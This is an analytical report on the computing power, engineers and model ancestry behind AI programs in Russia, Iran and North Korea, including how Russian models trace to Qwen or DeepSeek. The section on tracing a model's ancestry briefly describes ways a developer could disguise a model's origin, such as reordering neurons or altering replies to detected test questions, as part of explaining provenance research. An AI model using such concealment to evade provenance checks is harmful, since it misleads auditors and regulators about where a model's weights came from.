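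The most likely candidate is Huawei's Ascend 950 family of chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei aims to make 750,000 of its 950PR model in 2026, but ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has ordered $5.6 billion worth, and Alibaba and Tencent are buying too. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC takes about eight months to make each chip and loses many to defects. bne IntelliNews writes that Russian companies could wait years, because Chinese manufacturers serve domestic customers first.

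A training run like DeepSeek V3's would take 1,200 chips, less than 0.2 percent of Huawei's target, so China could supply them without slowing its own companies much if it wanted to. But the 950PR suits inference better than training, and Huawei planned to start shipping its training version, the 950DT, only in the last quarter of 2026. Engineers would also have to move away from CUDA, the Nvidia programming software on which most language models rely. Vedyakhin called CUDA a barrier for newcomers. For now, Chinese chips would help Sberbank more with serving GigaChat's users than with training a successor, although Sberbank could then move the freed Nvidia chips to training.

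### Rented computing power

A developer can also rent chips. The cloud provider Reg.oblako estimates that Russians spent about 17 billion rubles ($220 million) on renting dedicated GPU servers in 2025 and would spend twice that in 2026, according to ServerNews' *Расходы на аренду GPU-серверов в России достигли 17 млрд руб*. About 60 percent of this demand comes from AI. According to the news summary of Kiselev's essay, use of GPUs in Russian clouds rose by 507 percent in a year. Renting inside Russia only redistributes chips already in the country, and developers who need machines for months of training compete for them with customers who use models every day.

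Renting computing power abroad would add capacity without shipping hardware to Russia. It would also be cheap. At DeepSeek's estimate of $2 per chip-hour, the whole V3 run cost about $5.6 million. CNews reports that Russian customers are looking for capacity in friendly countries. Alexander Krainov, who directs AI development at Yandex, has said that Russian developers get around blocks to use foreign computing power, according to ProKazan's *Сбер и Яндекс заявили об отставании российского ИИ от китайского на полгода*. He called a hard border that reserved the best technology for others an extremely severe risk. His remarks suggest that foreign capacity matters to Russian developers, but don't show how much they use.

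Renting advanced chips abroad is getting harder. The EU had already banned such services for Russian entities in 2025. US rules in force since 19 November 2026 require a license to send advanced accelerators to any data center that serves countries barred from buying them, according to eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations*. The rules will be hard to enforce if a provider doesn't know who its customer is. But an order for thousands of chips over two months attracts more attention than a small one, so the rules should hinder pretraining more than fine-tuning.

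### Russia's budget, power and distance from the leaders

Estimates of Russian spending on AI hardware differ by a factor of six. bne IntelliNews puts the AI hardware budget of all Russian buyers at $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion but gives no source. ServerNews quotes an MWS Cloud estimate of more than 112 billion rubles ($1.5 billion) for the on-site GPU equipment market in 2025, including rental. That is near the bottom of bne's range but two to four times what CNews' sources estimate for AI servers alone, probably because the estimates count different things. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together planned to invest at least $635 billion in 2026, more than 250 times the highest estimate for Russia, though not all of that is for AI hardware.

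The chips for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would cost at least twice the highest estimate of Russia's annual spending on AI hardware. They would also use 15 to 20 percent of Russia's total data center capacity, which bne IntelliNews puts at 1.2 to 1.7 gigawatts, again without citing a source. Most of that capacity already serves other customers. Around Moscow, where most of the developers are, utilities refuse to connect new data centers because the grid has no spare capacity. A new data center from the online retailer Wildberries should reach 20 megawatts by 2027, which would be ample to train a model like DeepSeek V3 but is less than a tenth of what a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations needs.

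The heads of Russia's AI programs admit to a shortage of computing power. In June 2026 Gref said that Russia was six to eight months behind China, which was itself about six months behind the United States, and that a lack of computing power was the main reason. He called the gap "not critical", RIA Novosti reported in *Греф рассказал о темпах развития ИИ в России* (2026). In September he put the gap with China at about six months and expected it to last because Chinese companies faced practically no limits on computing power, according to Kommersant's *Греф назвал причину отставания российских ИИ-моделей от китайских*. At a conference that month, Krainov also warned that unequal access to computing power would leave Russia behind, BFM.ru reported. Other participants expected the gap to widen.

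Both companies want the state to help them get hardware, which gives them a reason to complain about shortages, and Gref also has a reason to understate GigaChat's lag. His six-month figure is also weak evidence of what Russia could do alone, because a Russian company can stay that close to China by building on models and methods that Chinese companies publish. How much of GigaChat is Sberbank's own work is disputed. If Chinese companies stopped publishing, the gap would depend much more on Russia's own chips.

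The comparison is less favorable on investment. ProKazan reports that Valery Stromov, who runs Yandex's assistant Alice, has said Western models receive 20 to 30 times as much investment as Alice AI. A team with a thirtieth of the money can still train a respectable model, but it can afford few failed experiments and must choose between training a larger model and serving more users with its current one.

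### Iran

Iran planned a GPU data center for 2025, but there is no public count of its accelerators. An older supercomputer, Simorgh, suggests a modest starting point. Built by Amirkabir University and unveiled by the government in 2021, it had a stated speed of 0.56 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second). Yandex's largest machine was listed in the international supercomputer rankings that year at 21.5 petaflops, nearly 40 times as fast. The comparison is rough because neither figure measures the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses, and Iran may have bought chips since then without announcing it.

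Sanctions have not kept computing equipment out of Iran entirely. In 2021 the blockchain analysis company Elliptic estimated that 4.5 percent of the world's bitcoin mining took place there, which implies large imports of specialized machines and hundreds of megawatts to run them. These machines can't train a language model, though, and most came from Chinese manufacturers who needed no US license. Iranian buyers can therefore import hardware in bulk when suppliers are willing, so the scarcity of advanced GPUs is a bigger obstacle than getting hardware across the border.

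Iran could supply the electricity for a single training run of DeepSeek V3's size, which needs about as much power as a few large office buildings. A national AI service would be harder to power because it must run all day and all year, and the government closed public offices in the summers of 2024 and 2025 to save electricity. Iran has no plant that can make AI accelerators, and no published figure separates its AI hardware budget from its spending on software, research and ordinary data centers.

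The war of 2026 makes even Iran's earlier plans a poor guide to what it can train. Strikes can destroy servers or stop a long training run by damaging power lines or cooling, and reconstruction competes with AI for money. There is no public estimate of Iran's losses in accelerators or data-center capacity. If the government has hidden a cluster of about a thousand modern chips, it could still train a model like DeepSeek V3, but nobody has produced evidence of such a cluster.

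### North Korea

The little evidence available about North Korean hardware concerns consumer equipment. In 2025 South Korea's Institute for National Security Strategy, a state think tank, reported that North Korean AI researchers had used one of Nvidia's GeForce cards, which are made for video games. Such cards are hard to keep out of North Korea because shops sell them worldwide and a single card fits in a suitcase. They are powerful enough for the work that North Korean scientists publish, such as speech and image recognition.

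Gaming cards are a poor basis for training a large language model. A card that sustained 25 trillion operations a second would take more than 4,000 years to do the work of DeepSeek V3's training. Two thousand of them would take two years if they never failed and exchanged data without delay. Memory is another obstacle. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters in total, so even at one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill 84 cards with 8 gigabytes of memory each. Training needs several times as much memory to hold the corrections to the weights and other intermediate results.

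North Korea could afford better chips. The FBI blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, more than 30 times the price of the chips in the smaller run. A lack of money is therefore probably not the main reason no large North Korean cluster has been found. Smuggled computer parts do enter the country, but there is no public estimate of how many are AI accelerators, and servers with eight top-end GPUs are heavier, rarer and easier to trace than gaming cards.

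If North Korea rented computing power, it would not need to ship in chips or run them on its weak power grid. It could easily afford a training run like DeepSeek V3's at $2 per chip-hour. But it would have difficulty keeping thousands of chips rented under a false identity for two months while sending trillions of tokens of text to the provider. Small rentals for experiments or fine-tuning are much more plausible. No public evidence shows that North Korea has rented a large training cluster, although a successful rental would probably leave little evidence.

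### People who can train models

A cluster can't train an advanced model without engineers who can keep thousands of chips working on one calculation, and such engineers are scarce everywhere. The team doesn't need to be large; DeepSeek's report on V3 lists roughly 200 contributors. Losing a few dozen experienced people can therefore hurt a national program more than losing thousands of ordinary programmers.

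Russia has lost both kinds. In December 2022 Shadaev, the digital development minister, told parliament that about 100,000 IT specialists, around 10 percent of the staff of Russian IT companies, had left the country that year and not returned. He added that about 80 percent of them still worked for Russian companies from abroad. The 100,000 figure covers all IT specialists, and no comparable total exists for people who train language models.

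The evidence of AI developers leaving Russia is anecdotal. One of Mironenko's sources knew several people with important positions in Yandex's language-model team who had moved abroad, some to OpenAI. Another said that a skilled developer can live very well in Russia but would find better pay and more professional satisfaction in the West. Founders leave as well. Kiselev's essay for the Carnegie Endowment cites Plata, a bank that uses advanced technology to assess credit risk in Latin America and whose founders all used to work at the Russian digital bank Tinkoff.

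Gref disagrees that talent is the problem. In his June remarks he called Russia's AI team "brilliant" and no worse than the American one, RIA Novosti reported. An employer is unlikely to say otherwise in public, but Yandex and Sberbank have trained language models for years, and that experience matters more than emigration totals. Valery Babushkin, who wrote a machine-learning textbook, told Mironenko that Russia was already a generation and a half behind, and expected high interest rates to widen the gap because language models need so much capital. His emphasis on capital fits the figures for chips and spending better than a general shortage of talent does.

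Iran trains many good engineers and loses many of them. About 12,000 Iranians were studying at American universities in the 2023–24 academic year, according to the Open Doors survey of foreign students. Since June 2025 a US travel ban has closed that route to most new applicants, and in August 2026 the US government also suspended its permissions for some academic exchanges. These measures could keep some talented people in Iran, but Iran can't offer them large clusters to learn on. Iran's war and economic troubles give engineers more reasons to leave. No published figure shows how many AI specialists have left.

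North Korea can stop its specialists from leaving, but it depends on study and joint research abroad to train them. A 2016 UN Security Council resolution suspended most scientific cooperation with people sponsored by the North Korean state, though governments can allow exceptions. Kim's 2024 survey nonetheless found joint research between North Korean and foreign scholars.

North Korea has capable programmers. In 2024 the UN's monitoring panel reported an estimate that about 3,000 North Korean IT workers were abroad and another 1,000 were working for foreign clients from inside the country. They earn money by writing software under false names. This work takes skill, but it doesn't teach them how to train a model on thousands of chips, and none of North Korea's published AI research required a cluster of that size.

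### The figures that are missing

The most useful missing figure for Russia is the number of working modern accelerators that Yandex and Sberbank could each devote to one training run. Their 2021 machines suggest that they could match DeepSeek V3's training compute with a long run on one cluster or a shorter run on several, and gray-market purchases since then should have made this easier. A few thousand H100-class chips in one data center would make their ability to match that compute certain rather than plausible. The number of chips that Russian companies rent abroad is also unknown, as is the number Sberbank has actually received from China.

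The uncertainty about Iran is wider. Its surviving stock could be a few hundred modern chips or several thousand, and the difference determines whether it could complete the smaller training run. Not even a rough count is available of any data-center GPUs North Korea has smuggled or rented. None of the three governments publishes how many of its employees have pretrained a large model.

The amount of computation used to train frontier models is also poorly measured. If the leading runs of 2026 used ten times Epoch's 2025 figure, 2,000 chips working at the speed of DeepSeek's would need about 240 years to complete one, instead of 24. But training methods have become more efficient, so a developer today can probably get a better model than DeepSeek V3 from the same amount of computation. Many of those methods are public because Chinese developers describe them in the reports they publish with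 their open-weight models.

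## What Russia's language models are built on

Most of Russia's best-known language models started from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen models. Yandex and T-Bank have said theirs did, and a newspaper's tests suggest that models from the phone company MTS and the online retailer Wildberries did too. The main exception is GigaChat, which Sberbank says it trained from scratch. Sberbank borrowed ideas and code from DeepSeek, but there is no good public evidence that it copied weights.

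### How to trace a model's ancestry

One model descends from another if its developer started from the other's weights, no matter how much training followed. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) similarly treats a model as derived if it was fine-tuned or compressed from another, but not if it was trained independently from scratch. An investigator can look for evidence of descent in the developer's documents, the architecture and tokenizer, the weights, or the model's answers.

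Russian companies gain prestige, and sometimes an advantage in state procurement, from models that count as domestic, so a company that admits in its documents to using Qwen is probably telling the truth. A claim to have trained a model from scratch needs more evidence, such as details of the training data or copies of the weights saved early in training.

A model's architecture specifies how many layers it has, how large they are and how they connect, while training determines the weights. Developers often reuse published architectures because this saves experiments and lets existing software run the model, so a shared architecture is weak evidence of shared weights. For example, Yandex's small model YandexGPT-5-Lite is labelled "llama", after Meta's architecture, on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. But *T-pro 2.0* (2025), a paper by T-Bank's engineers, who compete with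 Yandex, describes the Yandex model as fully pretrained and not adapted from another model.

The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, is a slightly better clue to a model's origin. A model has a set of weights for each entry in its tokenizer's vocabulary, so a developer who builds on an existing model usually keeps most of its vocabulary. But anyone can copy a published tokenizer and train new weights for it, and a developer can also alter the tokenizer of a model it builds on. T-Bank replaced 34,000 rarely used entries in Qwen3's vocabulary with Cyrillic ones. Across eight languages written in Cyrillic, the altered tokenizer averages 2.71 tokens per word, compared with 3.63 for Qwen3's and 2.89 for an open GigaChat model's. T-Bank's model would therefore look more Russian than GigaChat if judged only by its tokenizer, although its weights came from Alibaba.

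Comparing the weights directly gives much stronger evidence. Training from scratch starts with random numbers, so two such models end up with different weights even if they share an architecture and learn to do the same things. A simple measure is the cosine similarity of two lists of weights, *a* and *b*:

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

Identical lists score 1. Two unrelated lists of *n* random numbers centered on zero typically score about 1/√n in size, which is 0.0002 for a matrix of 25 million weights. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only a little, so a descendant's score tends to stay close to 1. Someone could try to hide a model's origin by reordering its neurons, which moves the weights around without changing the model's answers. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) allows for this by calculating its score from products of weight matrices, which stay the same when someone reorders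 the neurons between two matrices. In experiments, this score separated fine-tuned and compressed descendants from models that researchers had trained independently or by distillation. Much of the testing used small networks and GPT-2, an old model, and the paper warns that a score does not prove a model's origin without release records and human review.

Tests of this kind need the suspect model's weights. If a company offers its model only through a service, outsiders have to rely on the model's answers. *Stemma* (2026) builds a fingerprint from the probabilities that a known model assigns to possible next tokens, then checks for it in the suspect's replies. This assumes that the suspect's operator doesn't detect the test questions and alter the replies. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) relies on models retaining later training examples better than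 earlier ones. If a suspect's text reflects the order of another model's training examples, the two are probably related. Using this method to test for descent from Qwen would require Alibaba's records of the training order. According to *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026), some methods pick the most similar model from a list of candidates. These methods will name a parent even when the real one is not on the list, or when there is none.

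Ordinary conversation with a model is a much poorer guide to where its weights came from. A distilled model can sound like its teacher without sharing any weights, and fine-tuning can change how a model describes itself. GigaChat and YandexGPT evade politically sensitive questions, according to Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Sovereign Intelligence*. This is a sign of how their developers want them to behave, but it isn't evidence of the weights' origin.

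### The models built on Qwen

T-Bank has given the most detail about which models its own are built on. When it released T-Lite and T-Pro in December 2024, T-Bank (2024) said that both were based on Qwen2.5 and questioned the point of creating expensive models when it is possible to adapt the best on the market. Its next model, T-Pro 2.0, is built on Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion parameters. T-Bank trained it on another 40 billion tokens and then fine-tuned it on about 500,000 examples.

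Training on the 40 billion tokens took about 7.7 × 10²¹ operations by the 6 × N × D rule. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, according to the third-party notes *Qwen2.5 / Qwen3*, or about 6.9 × 10²⁴ operations for a model of this size. T-Bank's main training stage used about 1/900 as much computation as Alibaba's pretraining. Alibaba's models also wrote much of the training text. A Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters rewrote every answer in the 40 billion tokens, and either that model or DeepSeek V3 produced candidate answers for the general part of the fine-tuning. The model T-Bank used to grade those answers also started from Qwen3-32B.

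Yandex has also acknowledged building on foreign models. In documentation that bne IntelliNews quotes, Yandex said it started training the larger YandexGPT 5 model of early 2025 from the weights of Qwen2.5-32B instead of random ones. Its successor, Alice AI LLM, started from the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Yandex said that a full training cycle for Alice AI LLM took "an order of magnitude less time" than it would have with random weights.

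That statement is the best available measure of how much Alibaba's release helped Yandex. The 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 uses 22 billion parameters for each token, so pretraining it on 36 trillion tokens would take about 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations. At the speed assumed earlier, Yandex's largest 2021 supercomputer would need about 345 days for that, or about five weeks for a tenth of the work. These figures are only an illustration, because Yandex didn't say how many tokens it would have used if it had started from scratch, and a full cycle includes later training stages. Still, a capability that takes ten times as long to develop without open weights meets the definition of dependence. T-Bank's estimate that it saved up to 90 percent of the cost is similar in size.

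Yandex trained YandexGPT-5-Lite itself rather than building it on Qwen. The model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, according to *YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B-pretrain* (2025), a page by Featherless, which hosts the model. That comes to 7.2 × 10²³ operations, more than were used to train Chinchilla, and would take the same supercomputer about 52 days. The version fine-tuned to follow instructions came close to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in tests, d-economy.ru reported. Yandex could therefore nearly match Alibaba at a small scale but used Alibaba's weights for its large models, which suggests that it was limited more by computing power than by knowledge.

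A model family's name doesn't reliably show where its models came from. YandexGPT 5 includes both a model that Yandex pretrained itself and one that it built on Qwen. Yandex's *Alice, what’s new?* (2025), which announced Alice AI on 28 October 2025, calls the new family "Yandex’s most powerful enhanced models". That is a fair description of the product, though Alibaba probably did most of the pretraining behind Alice AI LLM. Performance doesn't reveal a model's origin either. www1.ru's *Yandex challenges GPT* (2026) reports that a newer model, Alice AI LLM Flash, beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini in 56 percent of comparisons on business tasks, by its developers' count. That result is possible whether the model's weights came from Qwen, an older Yandex model or a new pretraining run.

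There is less evidence about Cotype, made by MTS, and BerryLM, made by Wildberries. Novaya Gazeta Europe, a Russian newspaper in exile, tested the main Russian models and concluded that all of them except GigaChat were built on Qwen. bne IntelliNews, which reports these results, says the newspaper traced Cotype to Qwen2.5-32B, but doesn't name the version behind BerryLM or explain how the tests worked. The results match what T-Bank and Yandex have said about their own models, which is some reason to trust them on Cotype and BerryLM. Sberbank's developers write in *GigaChat Family* (2025) that MTS and Yandex are not transparent about how they trained their models, although Sberbank competes with both companies.

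The release dates are consistent with Russian companies waiting for new Alibaba models. T-Bank's first models appeared about three months after Qwen2.5, and Alice AI six months after Qwen3. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Russia's general strategy as building practical applications on Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek instead of developing large models from scratch. That description fits most of the large Russian models, but not GigaChat if Sberbank's account of it is true.

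### GigaChat's debt to DeepSeek

*GigaChat Family* describes Sberbank's models as built from scratch. The open model has 20 billion parameters, of which it uses 3.3 billion for each token. The developers trained it on 9.5 trillion tokens, which took about 1.9 × 10²³ operations, roughly a third of Chinchilla's training compute. The paper lists the kinds of web pages, books and code in the training data and says the team chose its tokenizer from more than a hundred candidates. It credits DeepSeek with ideas for the model's *mixture of experts*, a design that sends each token through only a few of many subnetworks. This detail makes the claim that the models were built from scratch more believable, but outsiders can't confirm it from the paper alone.

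The published files also point to DeepSeek. *GigaChat-20B-A3B-instruct*, a page on Sberbank's Hugging Face account, ai-sage, is tagged "deepseek" and lists two program files with DeepSeek's name in them. Those files define the architecture and its settings, so they are the same kind of evidence as the "llama" label on Yandex's small model. In January 2025, The Moscow Times (2025) wrote that DeepSeek's code is the basis of GigaChat MAX, a larger closed model.

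The Russia Program goes further and says that some prominent Russian products, including Sberbank's, are reportedly Chinese models with additional training. It presents no evidence that Sberbank's GigaChat contains copied weights, and bne IntelliNews calls GigaChat the only technically sovereign Russian AI. The newspaper's finding that GigaChat wasn't built on Qwen doesn't rule out that it uses DeepSeek's weights, but no reliable source has shown that it does.

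The resemblance to DeepSeek grew with GigaChat 3 Ultra, whose weights Sberbank published in November 2025, according to ai-sage's *GigaChat3* (2025). The model has 702 billion parameters and uses 36 billion for each token, while DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion and uses 37 billion. It also adopts DeepSeek's method of compressing what the model keeps in memory about the text so far. *GigaChat 3 Ultra & Lightning*, a page from Sberbank's developers (salute-developers), says DeepSeek V3 inspired the design but that the team trained the model from scratch, without third-party weights. The difference in size is slight evidence against simple copying, since one model's weights would not fit into the other unchanged.

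Sberbank moved further from DeepSeek's design with GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, released in July 2026. *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, the developers' description of the model, says it has 432 billion parameters and combines DeepSeek's kind of attention with a kind that needs less computation for long texts. Sberbank also published checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. If the checkpoints go back far enough, outsiders can see whether training began with nearly random weights. They can also compare GigaChat's weights with DeepSeek's. Either test would give much better evidence than the developers' word, and neither is possible for a closed model like GigaChat MAX.

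Even if Sberbank trained GigaChat from scratch, as it claims, GigaChat may have learned a great deal from foreign models. "From scratch" describes only the weights at the start of training, so the claim can be true even if much of the training text came from another developer's model. The training data for GigaChat 3 includes about 5.5 trillion synthetic tokens, meaning text that AI models wrote, such as questions with answers and solved mathematics problems. Sberbank's developers don't name those models. If they used Chinese open-weight models, as T-Bank did, GigaChat is partly a product of distillation.

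If GigaChat 3 Ultra processed each of those synthetic tokens once, that alone took about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, over a third of the computation in DeepSeek V3's training. If Sberbank's claim is true, then, a Russian company has already done pretraining on a comparable scale. The developers also say they trained GigaChat 3.5 in an 8-bit number format that Nvidia's A100 doesn't support, so Sberbank probably owns or rents newer chips.

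### How the Russian models compare with open ones

T-Bank's paper on T-Pro 2.0 includes results for several Russian and Chinese models. MERA is a general set of tests in Russian. In Arena Hard Ru, another AI model judges the answers to difficult Russian prompts. T-Math contains 331 Russian olympiad problems, and ruAIME is a translation of an American mathematics competition. Higher scores are better, and a dash means the paper gives no result.

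| Model | Starting weights | MERA | Arena Hard Ru | T-Math | ruAIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-Pro 2.0 | Qwen3-32B | 0.660 | 91.1 | 0.541 | 0.704 |
| Qwen3-32B | Random | 0.582 | 84.0 | 0.529 | 0.706 |
| YandexGPT 5 Pro | Qwen2.5-32B | – | 19.1 | 0.130 | 0.062 |
| GigaChat 2 Max | Random, according to Sberbank | 0.670 | 61.4 | 0.142 | 0.102 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Random | 0.677 | 92.7 | 0.278 | 0.319 |
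| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek V3's base model | – | 95.7 | 0.619 | 0.800 |

T-Bank's training clearly improved the general performance of Alibaba's Qwen in Russian but hardly changed its results in mathematics, so almost all of T-Pro's mathematical ability came from Alibaba. YandexGPT 5 Pro and GigaChat 2 Max did far worse in mathematics, partly because, unlike Qwen3 and DeepSeek R1, they don't work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which doesn't either, scored about the same as those two models.

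T-Bank ran these tests to promote its own model, and its rivals do better in other tests. LLM Reference (2026), a directory of models, reports that YandexGPT 5 Pro gave the better answer in 64 percent of comparisons with Qwen2.5-32B, the model it was built on. That figure probably comes from Yandex. Sberbank's technical blog announcing GigaChat MAX had earlier described Qwen as nearly unusable in Russian, The Moscow Times reported. A newer generation of Qwen later beat GigaChat 2 Max by a wide margin on T-Bank's Russian prompts.

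GigaChat's early results drew suspicion abroad. On HumanEval, a programming test, Sberbank's small open model scored 0.378, Qwen2.5 scored 0.854 and the closed GigaChat 2 MAX scored 0.871. In *Import AI 417*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found the jump between the two GigaChat models improbably large (Clark, 2025). He found the MERA scores more believable, with GigaChat 2 MAX at 0.67, close to DeepSeek V3. He was comparing a small model with a much larger one, so some jump was to be expected. Sberbank has since published the weights of large models with similarly high scores, so outsiders can check those scores.

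By Sberbank's own figures, those newer models roughly match Chinese models from several months earlier. *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra* reports an average score of 0.676 for that model, against 0.648 for a March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3 and 0.640 for the large Qwen3 model with reasoning switched off. Both Chinese models were more than half a year old by then. GigaChat 3.5 Ultra averages 60.1 on a different set of tests, just behind the 61.0 of DeepSeek V3.2, from late 2025. GigaChat does better on MERA but much worse on Terminal-Bench 2, which tests command-line work, scoring 13.5 to DeepSeek's 29.2.

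DeepSeek's newer V4 Flash was already available, but Sberbank compares GigaChat with it only before fine-tuning. There, GigaChat is slightly ahead on general knowledge and further ahead on programming. That is a respectable result for Sberbank's pretraining, although V4 Flash is a smaller model and the comparison omits the fine-tuned version that people use. The lag of roughly half a year matches Gref's estimate of how far Russia trails China.

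### What business customers use

Meduza reports that Yandex's own models accounted for 54 percent of the tokens used on its AI Studio platform in the first half of 2026. Foreign open-weight models accounted for another 42 percent, half of which went to Qwen. These figures classify models by the company that offers them, so Yandex's share includes Alice AI, which was developed from Qwen.

If all of that 54 percent came from descendants of Qwen, models with foreign ancestry would account for at least 96 percent of tokens, and Qwen and its descendants for about 75 percent. If it all came from models that Yandex pretrained itself, the foreign share would be at least 42 percent. The published figures don't show how customers divide their use among Yandex's models. But the flagship descends from Qwen, so the foreign share is probably well above 42 percent.

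Counting tokens introduces a smaller bias in the other direction. Qwen3's original tokenizer splits Cyrillic text into about a quarter more tokens than GigaChat's does. If Yandex's tokenizer is as efficient as GigaChat's, the same Russian document adds more tokens to Qwen's total than to Yandex's.

Use of Chinese models is also growing quickly on other platforms. On MTS's MWS Cloud, it grew elevenfold to 400 billion tokens in the first half of 2026, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Demand Surges* (2026). The article gives 261.1 billion for Qwen, 91.2 billion for GLM and 81.4 billion for Kimi. These add up to about 434 billion, more than the stated total, so at least one figure must be wrong or cover a different period. On Cloud.ru, total use of all models grew 18-fold in less than eight months, and the company told Kommersant that much of the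 demand was for Chinese models. On AI Studio, use of Chinese models grew more than fivefold in a year.

None of these figures measures what the Russian state uses. They cover businesses that rent access to models, while ministries, the armed forces and security services can run models on their own servers. One manufacturer estimates that the state sector bought more than half of Russia's AI servers, and models run on those servers would not appear in a cloud company's statistics. Government buyers also follow rules that favor Russian software, so they may use more models with Russian names than businesses do, though the weights of those models may not be Russian.

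### Sovereign and national models

Russian procurement rules have long allowed software containing foreign code to count as domestic. Since 2016 the government has kept a register of Russian software, and state buyers must generally choose from it when it lists a suitable product. The Russia Program explains that the rules limited foreign ownership and license payments abroad but did not restrict open-source code of any origin. An open-weight model costs nothing to license, so a Russian company could presumably build on one and still qualify. Separate criteria for AI software took effect only in March 2026.

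The AI law that the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed in July 2026 separates sovereign models from national ones, which may contain open-source foreign components. A sovereign model must come from a Russian company that controls every stage of development and deployment and keeps the data on servers in Russia, bne IntelliNews reports. If the accounts of their origins are right, Alice AI LLM, T-Pro 2.0, Cotype and BerryLM could be national models at best. GigaChat is the only large Russian model that could plausibly count as sovereign, though the smaller YandexGPT-5-Lite might also qualify.

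The national category, which lets models use open foreign components, is an admission that Russia can't yet fill its market with models made entirely at home, though officials don't describe it that way. When Sergey Boyarsky, who heads the Duma's information policy committee, presented the bill, he described a race among China, the United States and Russia. According to UNITED24 Media's *Inside Russia's "Sovereign AI" Plan* (2026), a report by a Ukrainian outlet that credits The Moscow Times, Rosneft objected to both categories in the draft on the grounds that Russia lacked the means to develop AI alone. Allowing open foreign components answers that objection only for the national category.

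A sovereign model can still depend heavily on foreign technology. The definition concerns who controls the work, so a company could apparently meet it while using American chips and a design published by DeepSeek. It is less clear whether training on text written by a foreign model would disqualify a developer. The Ministry of Digital Development, the law's only regulator, would need to inspect weights and training records to apply the categories properly. There is a risk of repeating what happened with the software register, which filled up with products that met the ownership rules but involved little original development.

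Natalya Kasperskaya, who runs the software company InfoWatch and lobbies for the Russian IT industry, said the law would cement the monopoly of Sberbank and Yandex. If the government reserves important contracts for sovereign models, Sberbank would gain more than Yandex, whose flagship model started from Alibaba's Qwen. Yandex could keep offering a national model, but only by building on models that foreign developers choose to publish. If Alibaba stopped releasing its best weights, Yandex would have to do more of the pretraining itself.

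## What Iran's and North Korea's AI programs are built on

Iran's national AI platform runs foreign open-weight models, including Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek, and the best-documented Persian language models are adapted from Llama or Mistral. North Korea's published research is mostly about small systems for tasks such as recognizing faces and processing speech, which its scientists could train without anyone else's weights. No public evidence shows that North Korea has made a large language model.

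### Iran's national platform

Iran's government began organizing a national AI program in 2023. That December, President Ebrahim Raisi ordered the creation of a national AI center and a committee to steer it, according to the security company Recorded Future. Work on the program's AI platform started in October 2024. Biometric Update's *Iran rolls out AI platform prototype amid facial recognition surveillance accusations* names Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, which several governments have sanctioned, among the institutions involved.

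The vice-presidency for science and technology oversees the project. *Iran unveils national open-source AI platform to align with global advancements*, published by its center for international cooperation (CISTC), credits 16 faculty members and more than 70 researchers. CISTC's *Iran launches national AI platform, smart pathway* describes a team of 100 that finished the prototype in five months. In March 2025 the team presented a set of services for developers rather than a chatbot. It included language models, models that interpret images, speech recognition, and tools for training models and monitoring them in use.

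Five months is enough time to assemble such a platform from existing software, but very little for a new team to also pretrain a large model. Vice-President Hossein Afshin said at the unveiling that the country's GPU farm would start work within days, so the prototype's language models can't have come from a long training run there. Iran Daily's *Iran to launch national GPU farm for AI training by late September* later reported that the farm was delayed by months.

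The platform stayed closer to schedule at first. CISTC's *Iran embarks on AI development with national open-source platform* announced a test version for September 2025 and a final release for March 2026. Al-Araby Al-Jadeed (2026), an Arabic newspaper based in London, reported that selected companies and universities got limited trial services in October 2025. The war with the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026, and in April the newspaper was still describing the platform's first version.

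### The claim that the platform is indigenous

CISTC writes that the developers used only indigenous technologies. In the same article, Hamidreza Rabiei, who heads one of the institutes behind the platform, says it relies on local tools and open-source software. Much open-source AI software comes from outside Iran, so the two statements are consistent only if "indigenous" includes foreign code that Iranians have installed and adapted. CISTC's *Iran to launch open-source AI platform with government support* reports that Afshin more frankly described the strategy as using successful global models and localizing them.

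The platform relies at least partly on foreign open-weight models. Al-Araby Al-Jadeed reports that it hosts more than 20 language models, including Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek, and that users choose among them. The report draws on a January 2026 interview that Hossein Asadi, Sharif University's representative in the project, gave to the Iranian news agency Mehr. The newspaper's timeline also says that the project had "developed" more than 20 language models for Persian and specialized data by September 2025. If these are largely the same models, "developed" must often mean fine-tuned or merely installed. No official has published a full list of the models and their origins, or named the foreign software that manages them.

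Iran's stated computing capacity makes it unlikely that many of Iran's other models were trained from scratch there. Al-Araby Al-Jadeed puts the capacity of Iran's AI infrastructure at about 10 petaflops and says the country plans to reach 300 to 400 in 2026. Meta used about 7.2 × 10²³ operations to train the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. If the 10 petaflops refer to the low-precision arithmetic that language models use, and the machines sustain a third of that speed, repeating that training run would take about seven years. The figure could instead refer to higher-precision arithmetic, in which case the real capacity is considerably higher. It may also leave out machines that the government doesn't discuss.

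Sharif's president, Masoud Tajrishi, made the strongest claim of independence when he told Al Jazeera (2026) that all the university's AI research was a purely national effort, because US sanctions and technological rivalry kept every country from sharing its expertise. He may well be right that no foreign government or company helped, but a university can download Llama without anyone's help, and he didn't name a model that his researchers had pretrained.

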